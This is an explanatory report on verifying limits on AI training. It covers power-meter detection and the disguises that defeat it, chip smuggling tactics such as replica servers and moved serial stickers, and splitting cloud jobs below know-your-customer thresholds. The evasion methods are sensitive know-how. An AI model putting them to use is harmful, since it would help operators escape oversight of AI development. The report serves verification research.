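The disguise that was hard for both detectors to catch leaves most of the weights unchanged, so it is more useful for adapting an existing model than for building a powerful new one. It is therefore less of a concern for a monitor enforcing a ban on large new training runs than for one enforcing a ban on all training.

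The inference in these recordings was also simpler than at a real service, because the models only read blocks of text in a loop and never generated an answer. Nobody has yet shown that the probe can distinguish training from inference on a busy chatbot's irregular traffic.

### One meter for the whole building

A building meter is much easier to install than thousands of probes, but it measures only the total power used inside. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large facility, because companies keep them private, so they simulated one. Its main job, either training or inference, used 90% of the computing power, and smaller training jobs used the rest. The detector therefore had to pick out one strong rhythm among several weak ones.

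Real training rhythms wander, because chips overheat, networks get congested and every chip waits for the slowest. The detector therefore follows a moving rhythm, using a method borrowed from sonar. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping stretches of 16 seconds. For each stretch it measures how far the power swings at each of 23 frequencies stand out from the typical swing. It then chooses one frequency per stretch so as to make this score as high as possible:

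score = (total contrast along the path − total frequency steps) ÷ 36

Contrast is the logarithm of the signal's strength relative to the median, and each move to a neighbouring frequency subtracts one point from the score. Training scores high because its rhythm stays strong and its frequency changes slowly, while inference scores low because its strongest frequency jumps around.

When the operator did not try to hide training, this detector caught at least 96% of training runs from a single five-minute observation, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency did almost as well when the power draw's rhythm was perfectly steady, but its detection rate fell from 98% to 59% when the rhythm drifted by only 0.1 cycles per second.

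A simple meter will do, but it must take at least two readings per second and average power over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that adds up consumption over many minutes would be useless for this.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows the method and tried eight disguises at 46 settings. The detector still caught at least 95% of observations at 43 of them. Only one disguise, which made the amount of work in each cycle extremely uneven, hid more than half of the observations. One version hid 55% of five-minute observations, and another hid 73%.

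### How a day of evidence adds up

A large training run lasts weeks or months, so a monitor can combine many weak observations. A single alarm isn't enough evidence, because an innocent data centre sets off about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead keep a running total that starts at 1. After each observation, they work out *p*, the share of observations from innocent data centres that would score at least as high, and multiply the total by 1/(2√*p*).

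A score that only 1% of innocent observations would reach multiplies the total by 5. A median score, which half of them would reach, multiplies it by 0.71. The monitor raises the alarm when the total passes 1,000, so five scores in a row at the 1% level would be enough. At an innocent site the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that it ever grows a thousandfold is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the monitor watches.

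Within six hours, this test caught every run that used the less effective version of the disguise. Of the runs that used the version that hid 73% of observations, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

The detector caught only 87% of runs within a day because its chance of exposing a run in a single observation, 27% on average, varied greatly between runs. If every observation had an independent 27% chance of exposing the run, hardly any run would escape detection across 288 of them. But each run kept its own rhythm all day, and at some rhythms the disguise worked almost perfectly. Those runs triggered the detector in only 1–7% of observations, little more than an innocent site would. About 26 of the 200 simulated runs went undetected all day. For 25 of them the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would probably not have caught them in a month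 either.

The 87% may therefore be too high for an operator who knows the detector. Kimpson and colleagues gave each run a random rhythm, but such an operator could choose one at which the disguise works well, as far as the model and hardware allow. But the detector can also be improved. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of using only the best one, raised detection of single observations from 28% to 36%.

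### The price of a disguise

The uneven schedule makes the model learn less from the same amount of data, though it doesn't slow the chips down. A model improves through many updates, each based on a batch of examples. In the formula that Kimpson and colleagues use, an update on *B* examples makes progress proportional to *B*/(*B* + *N*), where *N* is a critical batch size that varies between models. If *B* equals *N*, doubling the batch increases progress by only a third. The disguise makes some batches very large, so much of the computing spent on them is wasted.

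To measure how much extra computing the disguise requires, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 400 million tokens (pieces of text). The version of the disguise that hid 55% of observations needed 267% more computing to reach the same quality as honest training. The version that hid 73% needed 93% more, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings for it. An informed evader would have no reason to choose the version that needs more computing and hides less, so the 267% figure is not much of a deterrent.

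Suppose an undisguised training run needs 10,000 H100s for 100 days and each chip costs $2 an hour. The run would use 24 million chip-hours and cost $48 million.

| Schedule | Total cost | Days with 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $48 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| Better disguise, tuned (+81%) | $87 million | 181 | 18,100 |
| Better disguise, untuned (+93%) | $93 million | 193 | 19,300 |
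| Weaker disguise (+267%) | $176 million | 367 | 36,700 |

A rich company could probably afford the extra $39 million. The 81-day delay could matter more in a race with competitors, and avoiding it would take 8,100 more chips and 8 megawatts more power.

But the operator doesn't risk the whole sum. If the monitor catches the run on the first day, the operator has spent only about half a million dollars. An agreement that relies on this kind of detection needs a penalty well above the cost of the wasted computing.

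Gargiulo measured how much disguises slow training on real hardware and got similar results. The four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% on the four models for which Gargiulo reports figures, so the same amount of training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

The formula gives only a rough estimate of how much extra computing the uneven schedule would require for a frontier model. For the weaker disguise, the estimate ranges from 53% to 184%, depending on the critical batch size, and is lower when that size is large compared with the operator's normal batches. Even that range may be wrong, because the formula predicted 163% for the small model, well below the measured 267%.

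### What kind of work, and how much

A monitor that finds a training rhythm still doesn't know how large the run is. This matters if an agreement allows small runs and forbids large ones, because both have a rhythm. The monitor could estimate the amount of computing from the total energy, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that energy gives only a weak limit on that amount.

Detection is difficult because the energy an operation uses varies. On an A100, operations in the same number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, depending on the numbers involved. A monitor has to accept any energy total that an honest operator's work could have used. If an operator's declared work uses less than the highest acceptable total, the operator can use the difference for hidden work, as long as the chip has time to run it.

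Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. With the measured values, the most hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a multiple of the chip's full capacity, is roughly the smaller of two limits:

- 2.14*h* + 0.26, set by the spare energy
- 2(1 − *h*), set by the spare time

The limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where the result is 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast. Real schedules may never reach this worst case. In a test, a chip did hidden work worth 0.41 of its capacity while using no more energy than an honest run.

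If the monitor repeated the declared work on its own chips to learn how much energy it really uses, the worst case would fall from 1.16 to about 0.34. But this works only if the monitor also knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, and nobody has deployed a way to observe that independently. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays at around 1. A power meter is therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on training than a cap on its size.

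### What the tests leave out

The main weakness of the building-meter results is that both the training and the inference are simulated. The training model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real service. Their alarm threshold depends on the inference model, so if real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, a monitor would have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms and would then miss more training.

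They also showed that other work can easily be mistaken for training. They simulated five non-training loads with a similar cycle, including inference requests that arrived in regular waves. Three different detectors each flagged all five in at least 97% of observations. A monitor could list the harmless rhythms at each site and ignore them, but an operator who learned what was on the list could try to make its training match one of those rhythms.

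All three research teams invented the disguises they tested, and none had the money or motive of a government that wants to cheat. A longer search might find better disguises. Kimpson and colleagues' second version of the uneven schedule was a variation on the first, yet it hid more and slowed training only about a third as much. Kimpson and colleagues tested disguises only one at a time, and measured the slowdown for only four of the eight. Rahman and Tajdari changed only ordinary training software, not the low-level programs that control the chip's individual calculations.

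Some of these gaps favour the detector. A run on thousands of chips has a stronger rhythm than a single chip can produce, and in the telemetry study, spreading work over several chips made it easier to detect. The most useful missing experiment would be to train a model on a large cluster and record all three signals at once while an independent team tries to hide the training.

### Smoothing the power for the grid

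An innocent operator may weaken the signal by installing equipment to protect the electricity grid. A building whose demand swings by megawatts every second can disturb generators and other customers. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest-level alert about data centres and similar loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", too fast for grid operators to respond. Federal regulators then ordered new reliability standards (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, 2026). In November, NERC and PJM, a large American grid operator, submitted separate proposals (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

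Engineers have several ways to smooth the load. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a power supply for a rack of chips that spreads sudden jumps in power over 30 seconds or more. If it worked like a simple 30-second average, it would leave at most about 1% of a one-second swing. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) reviews batteries, supercapacitors and chip software that makes power fall more gradually when a job ends. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes timing several training jobs so that their peaks don't coincide, which needs no energy storage.

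Moderate smoothing may do little harm to detection. The detector compares the training rhythm with other fluctuations at nearby frequencies, so if the equipment shrinks them all equally, the rhythm should still stand out until it falls below the meter's own noise. Smoothing that targets particular frequencies is a bigger problem. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes targeting the frequencies at which the grid tends to oscillate. Kimpson and colleagues simulated weakening a band of frequencies near the training rhythm. Removing half of the signal in that band made almost no difference, but removing 90–100% near the middle of the detector's range cut detection to 45–63%.

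They expect that storage able to flatten the load completely would erase the rhythm, but they did not simulate it. Such storage needs high power and durability more than it needs energy capacity. At a 10-megawatt site, a 30% drop once a second is a 3-megawatt swing, but smoothing it moves only about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per cycle. The storage would repeat this cycle 86,400 times a day, which wears out batteries but suits supercapacitors. Smoothing may still be hard to do well at the largest sites. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls high-performance smoothing with batteries an open challenge.

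For an operator trying to hide training, full smoothing would be a much better disguise than an uneven schedule. It wouldn't slow the model's learning, so the operator would avoid the 81–93% penalty and would only have to buy the equipment and lose some energy. The equipment wouldn't look suspicious either, since grid rules may give honest operators the same reason to buy it.

The monitor can respond by placing its meter between the storage and the chips, where the rhythm is still present. It could also meter the storage itself, which can only cancel the rhythm by charging and discharging in time with it. Either approach needs only a few meters if the storage serves a whole building or row of racks. If the storage is inside each rack, as in *EasyRider*, the monitor needs a meter in every rack and much closer access to the operator's machines.

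## Do chip supply-chain records survive smugglers who know how they are checked?

A power meter is useful only in a data centre that the monitor already knows about. Supply-chain records could help the monitor find the others, because every AI chip starts in one of a few factories and several companies record it on its way to a user. Smugglers know this too, and since March 2026 prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described in some detail how they believe smugglers evaded the checks.

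### From the factory to the buyer

Nvidia designs AI chips but doesn't make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a logic chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten report that no other company can package AI chips at a comparable scale or with as few defects. New firms rarely enter these early stages because a factory costs billions of dollars, depends on lithography machines that only ASML sells, and needs years of practice before most of its chips work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories are needed for AI chips.

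After packaging, Nvidia usually sells the chips to server makers, which build them into complete machines. A machine may then go through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling, as Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview.

Companies in the chip supply chain keep records for their own reasons. The factory counts the wafers it processes and the working chips it gets from them. Manufacturers give each chip and server a serial number, and every sale produces an invoice. Buyers of export-controlled chips may also have to sign an end-user statement, in which they name who will use the chips and promise not to pass them on. Customs offices in the exporting and importing countries record the type and value of a shipment. Later, the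 seller or a government may audit the buyer by visiting the site and comparing serial numbers with a list.

A chip registry would combine these records in one database listing every chip's owner and location, updated at each transfer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a central registry alongside remote location checks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals. Most include a registry, but only three would send inspectors to chip factories, and only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

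### Why follow chips instead of looking for buildings?

Scher and Thiergart give three arguments for tracking chips. The first is that a government could split a training run among sites too small to find. Even if using 20 sites made the run 30% more expensive, a government set on cheating could afford it. The problem also gets worse over time, because chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. In three years, a site drawing 2.5 megawatts could do the computing that takes 10 megawatts today, and it would be much harder to spot from above.

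Their second argument is that an AI agreement is about chips, and most data centres don't contain the relevant ones. In 2024, more than 80% of data centre power went to other work. Some data centres run classified government networks, where no government would welcome foreign inspectors. Inspectors who got in would mostly be looking for AI chips anyway.

The third argument is that the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten add that tracking, unlike satellite detection, has no cluster size below which it stops working, although 100 chips are easier to steal in transit than 10,000. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

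All of this depends on whether the monitor can track a chip after it leaves the factory. Companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That was expensive and open to abuse, and it is hardly practical for millions of chips. Sellers now rely mainly on paperwork and occasional audits.

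### Thousands of servers that did not work

The best evidence on how such audits hold up is a criminal case involving Super Micro, a California server manufacturer. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and outside broker Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send servers containing controlled AI chips to China. The details below are allegations from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

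Prosecutors say the defendants directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Super Micro's compliance staff received false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server's price, that would be about 10,000 chips.

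Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. The real servers were already gone, so the defendants allegedly filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They later reused some of these for a US Commerce Department inspection. Before it, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers between the boxes and the replicas, then packed the replicas in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Prosecutors call it an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say whether it succeeded.

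Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* in Tom's Hardware. The plea makes the prosecutors' account much harder to dismiss, but it does not settle every detail or establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

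If the allegations are true, keeping the audit procedure secret would not have helped much, because two of the three defendants worked for the company that carried it out. The disguise was also very cheap. Nobody has published the price of the replicas, but 5,000 of them at $1,000 each would cost $5 million, or 0.2% of the price of the servers. By comparison, the best disguise against a building power meter increased the computing needed for training by 81–93%.

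### Orders in someone else's name

In December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth person to the case, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, who is also a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and for customers in China. One of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the department's account in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

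Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business". Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed* (2026). But blocking a company by name achieves little if somebody else places its orders, as prosecutors allege Shao did.

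Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect certain boxes during a site visit. Nvidia, which the charges do not accuse of direct involvement, put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in July 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). On this account, the request to inspect the boxes worked even though nobody opened them, because Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed after it refused. The boxes may still have held nothing illegal. Nvidia also had other reasons for suspicion, because US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since May 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records two months before the ban.

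Huang also testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). A Taiwanese case shows why a longer chain makes control harder. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people for allegedly smuggling servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold these servers only to approved buyers, who had to sign an end-user agreement, and orders of eight or more triggered an on-site inspection.

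A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech allegedly obtained approved status, declared itself the end user and ordered 130 servers at once through a distributor, rather than seven at a time as a smuggler who knew that rule might be expected to do. The order came to about 1,000 chips if each server held eight. The distributor's involvement reportedly shielded Flying Tiger from some of Super Micro's scrutiny. The inspection rule was based on order size, but the alleged fraud concerned the buyer's identity and intentions.

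### Counting chips and reading labels

Production counts are much harder to falsify than the records smugglers allegedly forged in these cases. TSMC has to count its output to bill its customers, and the customers count what they receive. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so the three memory makers' sales provide an independent check.

A dishonest factory would have the best chance of hiding chips by underreporting its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If 48 of the 60 chips on a wafer work but the factory reports 45, it hides about 6% of its working chips. But those chips need memory to become useful products, so the factory's partners will buy about 7% more memory than the reported chips require. To avoid exposure through these purchases, even a factory that knows how the monitor counts would need a memory maker's help or a secret stockpile of memory.

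This protection is limited because the count covers only factories that cooperate, and China makes some AI chips at home. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that the monitor can't track, which would be a very large concession for a government. They think secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today because such factories are so large and complex, but they expect them to become more practical if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

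A serial-number sticker identifies a server only as long as nobody copies the sticker or moves it to another server. Comparing stickers with a list is a weak check because the smuggler already knows the serial numbers. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the serial number is a key that anyone handling the server can read. Invoices and end-user statements are no better, because the buyer writes them or supplies the facts in them.

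Better shipping records would help against only some kinds of smuggling. Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* identifies 11 possible smuggling tactics and proposes certified distributors, approved logistics firms and digital waybills. The logistics firms would report any shipment that did not arrive on time so that officials could make a spot check. This should help against theft and diversion on the way to the buyer. In the Super Micro case, however, the servers allegedly reached Company-1 as declared and went to China afterwards, so every waybill to Company-1 could have been in order. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports that US authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments. These trackers could reveal an onward journey.

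### How to tell a replica from a server

Inspectors can use much better checks than reading labels. The most useful are those that a fake server can pass only if it contains most of what makes a real one valuable.

| Check | What a fake needs to pass | What the check still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the label | A copied or moved sticker | Almost everything |
| Open the case | Convincing parts inside | Broken, old or counterfeit chips |
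| Switch it on and read the serial numbers electronically | Electronics that give the expected answers | Cheap hardware programmed to imitate a better chip |
| Run a demanding calculation, with the network disconnected, and time it | Enough real computing power | Whether this is the same server that the buyer bought |
| Ask the chip to sign a fresh message | The secret key from the chip | Whether the server will be there tomorrow |

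The non-working replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed as soon as an inspector tried to run anything on them. The timed calculation is especially hard to get around, because only a valuable AI server can pass it. A smuggler might borrow one from another site, but signed messages from the chips would reveal the substitution unless someone had extracted the keys. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may need better protection against key extraction.

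These tests need electricity, and a warehouse may not have enough. At about a kilowatt per chip, an eight-chip server draws roughly 8 kilowatts. But the inspector can test a random sample. Suppose the warehouse holds 1,000 servers and the inspector properly tests ten chosen at random. If half of the 1,000 are replicas, the chance that all ten are real is about 1 in 1,000. A smuggler who wanted at least an even chance of passing could replace only about 7% of the servers. The large-scale fraud alleged in the Super Micro case would almost certainly fail, even if the smuggler knew the whole procedure except which servers the inspector would choose.

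CSET's researchers judged verification methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and timed location checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security. The Super Micro allegations suggest that a physical inspection meets the criteria only if the inspector tests the machines, since looking at sealed boxes in person reveals little more than seeing them on video.

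Video is weaker because the buyer controls what the camera sees. Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a buyer could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI. But on-site visits are costly, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the responsible US agency, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar therefore suggests reserving visits for high-risk exports and having the bureau accredit independent auditors to make some of them. Remote location checks are cheaper, but they reveal little while servers are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when the alleged diversion took place.

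Even a perfect audit may come too late to stop smuggling. Super Micro's audit came about three months after the $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. It could have stopped later sales to Company-1 and produced evidence for a prosecution, but it could not have brought the chips back. A visit soon after each large delivery would limit how much a buyer could divert before anyone noticed.

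### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Indictments and news reports have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the first is a number of chips and the second is a measure of computing capacity.

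Epoch AI could document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Investigators and journalists have found a little under half of the smuggled capacity if the median estimate of the total is right, and less than a fifth if the highest is right. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg, because researchers can't tell from the known cases how much remains hidden. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because a smuggler who staged warehouses full of replicas left much more evidence than one who quietly sold a few servers at a time.

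In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs officers but less reason to mislead Chinese ones, who don't enforce American law.

The mismatch could also have innocent causes. Customs offices may classify the same machine differently, and goods that travel through a third country can appear as exports to that country but as imports from Malaysia. The method may also work less well now that it is public, because importers could describe the goods differently in China or smugglers could choose another route. But they can't change the figures already recorded for 2024 and 2025, so investigators can still use those figures to look for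 past shipments.

### What missing chips can prove

A monitor who knows how many chips the factories made can subtract the chips it has found:

unaccounted for = made − found − scrapped − still in transit or storage

Public data allow only a rough version of this calculation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belonging to smaller companies or unidentified owners. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden data centres.

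Not all of the 4.5 million should be treated as suspicious. Nobody has physically counted them or the other 15.7 million. Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips largely from company earnings, analysts' estimates and capital spending. In April 2026, it found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. This had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the "Other" category, which is around 5% of the estimated world total and equivalent to a hundred 10,000-chip data centres.

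A treaty body with access to factory and company records could do much better, but small errors would still matter. A 1% error in a total of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, enough for 20 data centres with 10,000 chips each. To notice that the chips for one such data centre were missing, the monitor would need to account for the world's chips to within 0.05%. Scrap makes this harder because an operator could report working chips as broken. If owners discarded 2% of their chips each year, about 400,000 would come off the records annually. The monitor would have to collect the discarded chips or watch their owners destroy them.

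If the gap between the chips in supply-chain records and the chips a monitor has found is larger than the possible errors, somebody must have chips the monitor has not found. The gap also puts an upper limit on how much hidden computing can exist, which no search for buildings can do. But it doesn't show where the chips are, whether anyone is hiding them, or what they are used for. Use is unclear even when the owners are known, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership, and most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they train on.

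Matching totals prove even less if owners report their own holdings. A registry based on the paperwork in the Super Micro case would have listed Company-1 as the owner of $2.5 billion worth of servers. An inspector counting them would have found thousands of correctly labeled boxes in a warehouse, and the totals might have matched while the real servers were running in China.

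## Does checking cloud customers' identities work when customers know the rules?

An operator can train a powerful model on chips rented by the hour from cloud providers, without smuggling chips or hiding a building. Rented chips stay in a declared data centre and have a known owner, so counting missing chips would not reveal this use. The monitor depends on the provider to know who the customer is and how much computing they use. Know-your-customer checks would make this a legal duty, but customers can also find out what the law requires.

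### What a cloud provider sees

Cloud providers log each customer's chip-hours and chip types for billing. They also know how the chips are networked, because customers training a large model usually order a tightly connected cluster. Providers generally can't see the customer's code or data. Contracts forbid them to look, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible.

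Identity documents are weak evidence because they come from the customer. A front company can provide a genuine certificate of incorporation, a real director and a working bank account without revealing who controls it. If the customer is a reseller, the provider may not know who uses the chips.

Usage records come from the provider's own billing system, so a customer that lies about what it is doing with 3,000 chips still can't make the bill show 300. A provider that colludes with the customer removes this protection, because it can falsify both kinds of record. The United States considered this risk real enough to blacklist the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in November 2026 over suspected chip diversion (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

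### A proposal borrowed from banking

Much of the current debate goes back to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), although Microsoft had already suggested something similar. Egan and Heim proposed that providers investigate only customers whose total use passes a threshold, initially about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time.

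The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into FLOP. It would get warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached 100% without passing the checks. Those checks would cover the customer's directors, its beneficial owners (anyone who owns at least 25% or exercises substantial control), and its purpose in renting the chips. The provider would compare the answers with government registries and report high-risk customers, such as those with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern.

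Chip-hours only roughly indicate the size of a training run. Egan and Heim note that developers also rent chips for experiments, so their total use may be two to four times what the final run needs. A customer could therefore exceed the threshold while training a model well below it, which is a tolerable error if the only consequence is some paperwork.

### The rules in December 2026

For years, American export law barely applied to cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one legally.

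Attempts to close this gap have moved slowly. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024)). A public archive still lists the rule as unfinished. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to let the bureau regulate remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was awaiting action, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Another bill, introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

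Under a separate rule, the bureau allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

The biggest change came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a lot of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies with an ultimate parent in one of those places, so data centres have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

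The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. It limits how many chips a customer can use at once, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold counts all the computing a customer does over time.

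The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media. That gives customers a reason to describe other work as recommendation. Avellar suggests cloud providers could compare a customer's stated use with public records of its business. The comparison would expose a shell company with no shoppers, but not a large online retailer also training a forbidden model.

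The new rule is also much narrower than Egan and Heim's proposal because it concerns only customers linked to particular countries. No American rule yet makes providers identify everyone who rents enough chips to train a frontier model. The European Union places the main duties on developers, and Britain tests models only if the companies that build them agree, according to Ansari.

### Staying just below the threshold

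If the threshold is published, customers know how much computing they can rent without being checked. Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near the threshold, because most AI projects need either far less computing than a frontier model or at least as much. If so, a customer at 70% of the threshold would stand out. But their expectation applies to customers with no reason to stay below the threshold, and a law requiring checks above it would give customers a reason to do so.

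Even law-abiding companies adjust to such limits. The November rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. On the day it took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators to assess whether their sites counted as linked and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows how quickly a published definition can influence the way companies set up the data centers it is meant to measure.

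### One job, five providers

Suppose a law requires identity checks above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a customer wants to run a training job twice that size. If each H100 performs 2.5 × 10²² FLOP a year, the job needs 16,000 chips for six months. The customer divides the job equally among five providers that each charge $2 per chip-hour.

| | One provider's records | All five providers' records |
|---|---|---|
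| Chips rented | 3,200 | 16,000 |
| Chip-hours | 14 million | 70 million |
| Bill | $28 million | $140 million |
| Share of the threshold | 40% | 200% |
| Network traffic | Heavy traffic to four outside sites | The same traffic arriving at the other sites |

The customer's usage at each provider would be too low to trigger even the 50% warning, but the providers' combined records would show a job well over the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information, which American antitrust law may restrict. They point out that regulators have accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats, and that cryptography can let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

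Matching customer names would work only if the customer used the same name everywhere. A customer using five front companies would appear in the pooled records as five apparently unrelated customers. To link them, the providers would have to notice that the companies shared an owner or a source of money, or that their chips started work on the same day and exchanged data constantly.

That exchange of data is the main drawback of dividing the job. If the model has 500 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, a full set of corrections is 1 terabyte. To combine the corrections from five sites efficiently, each site has to send about 1.6 terabytes, which takes 128 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection. Doing this after every second of computing would be far too slow. If the sites exchanged corrections only after every 500 seconds of computing, the run would take about 26% longer,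 or seven and a half months instead of six.

The extra time would add about $7 million to each provider's bill. Each site would also send about 50 petabytes of data, which would cost another $2.5 million at an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte. The whole job would cost nearly $190 million instead of $140 million. This estimate leaves out that less frequent exchanges might make the model learn more slowly, but better methods of training across sites could reduce the cost.

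Billing records include the hours that chips spend waiting as well as working, so the delay would raise each provider's total from 40% to just over 50% of the threshold and set off the first warning. The customer could avoid this by dividing the job further, but would need more contracts and front companies.

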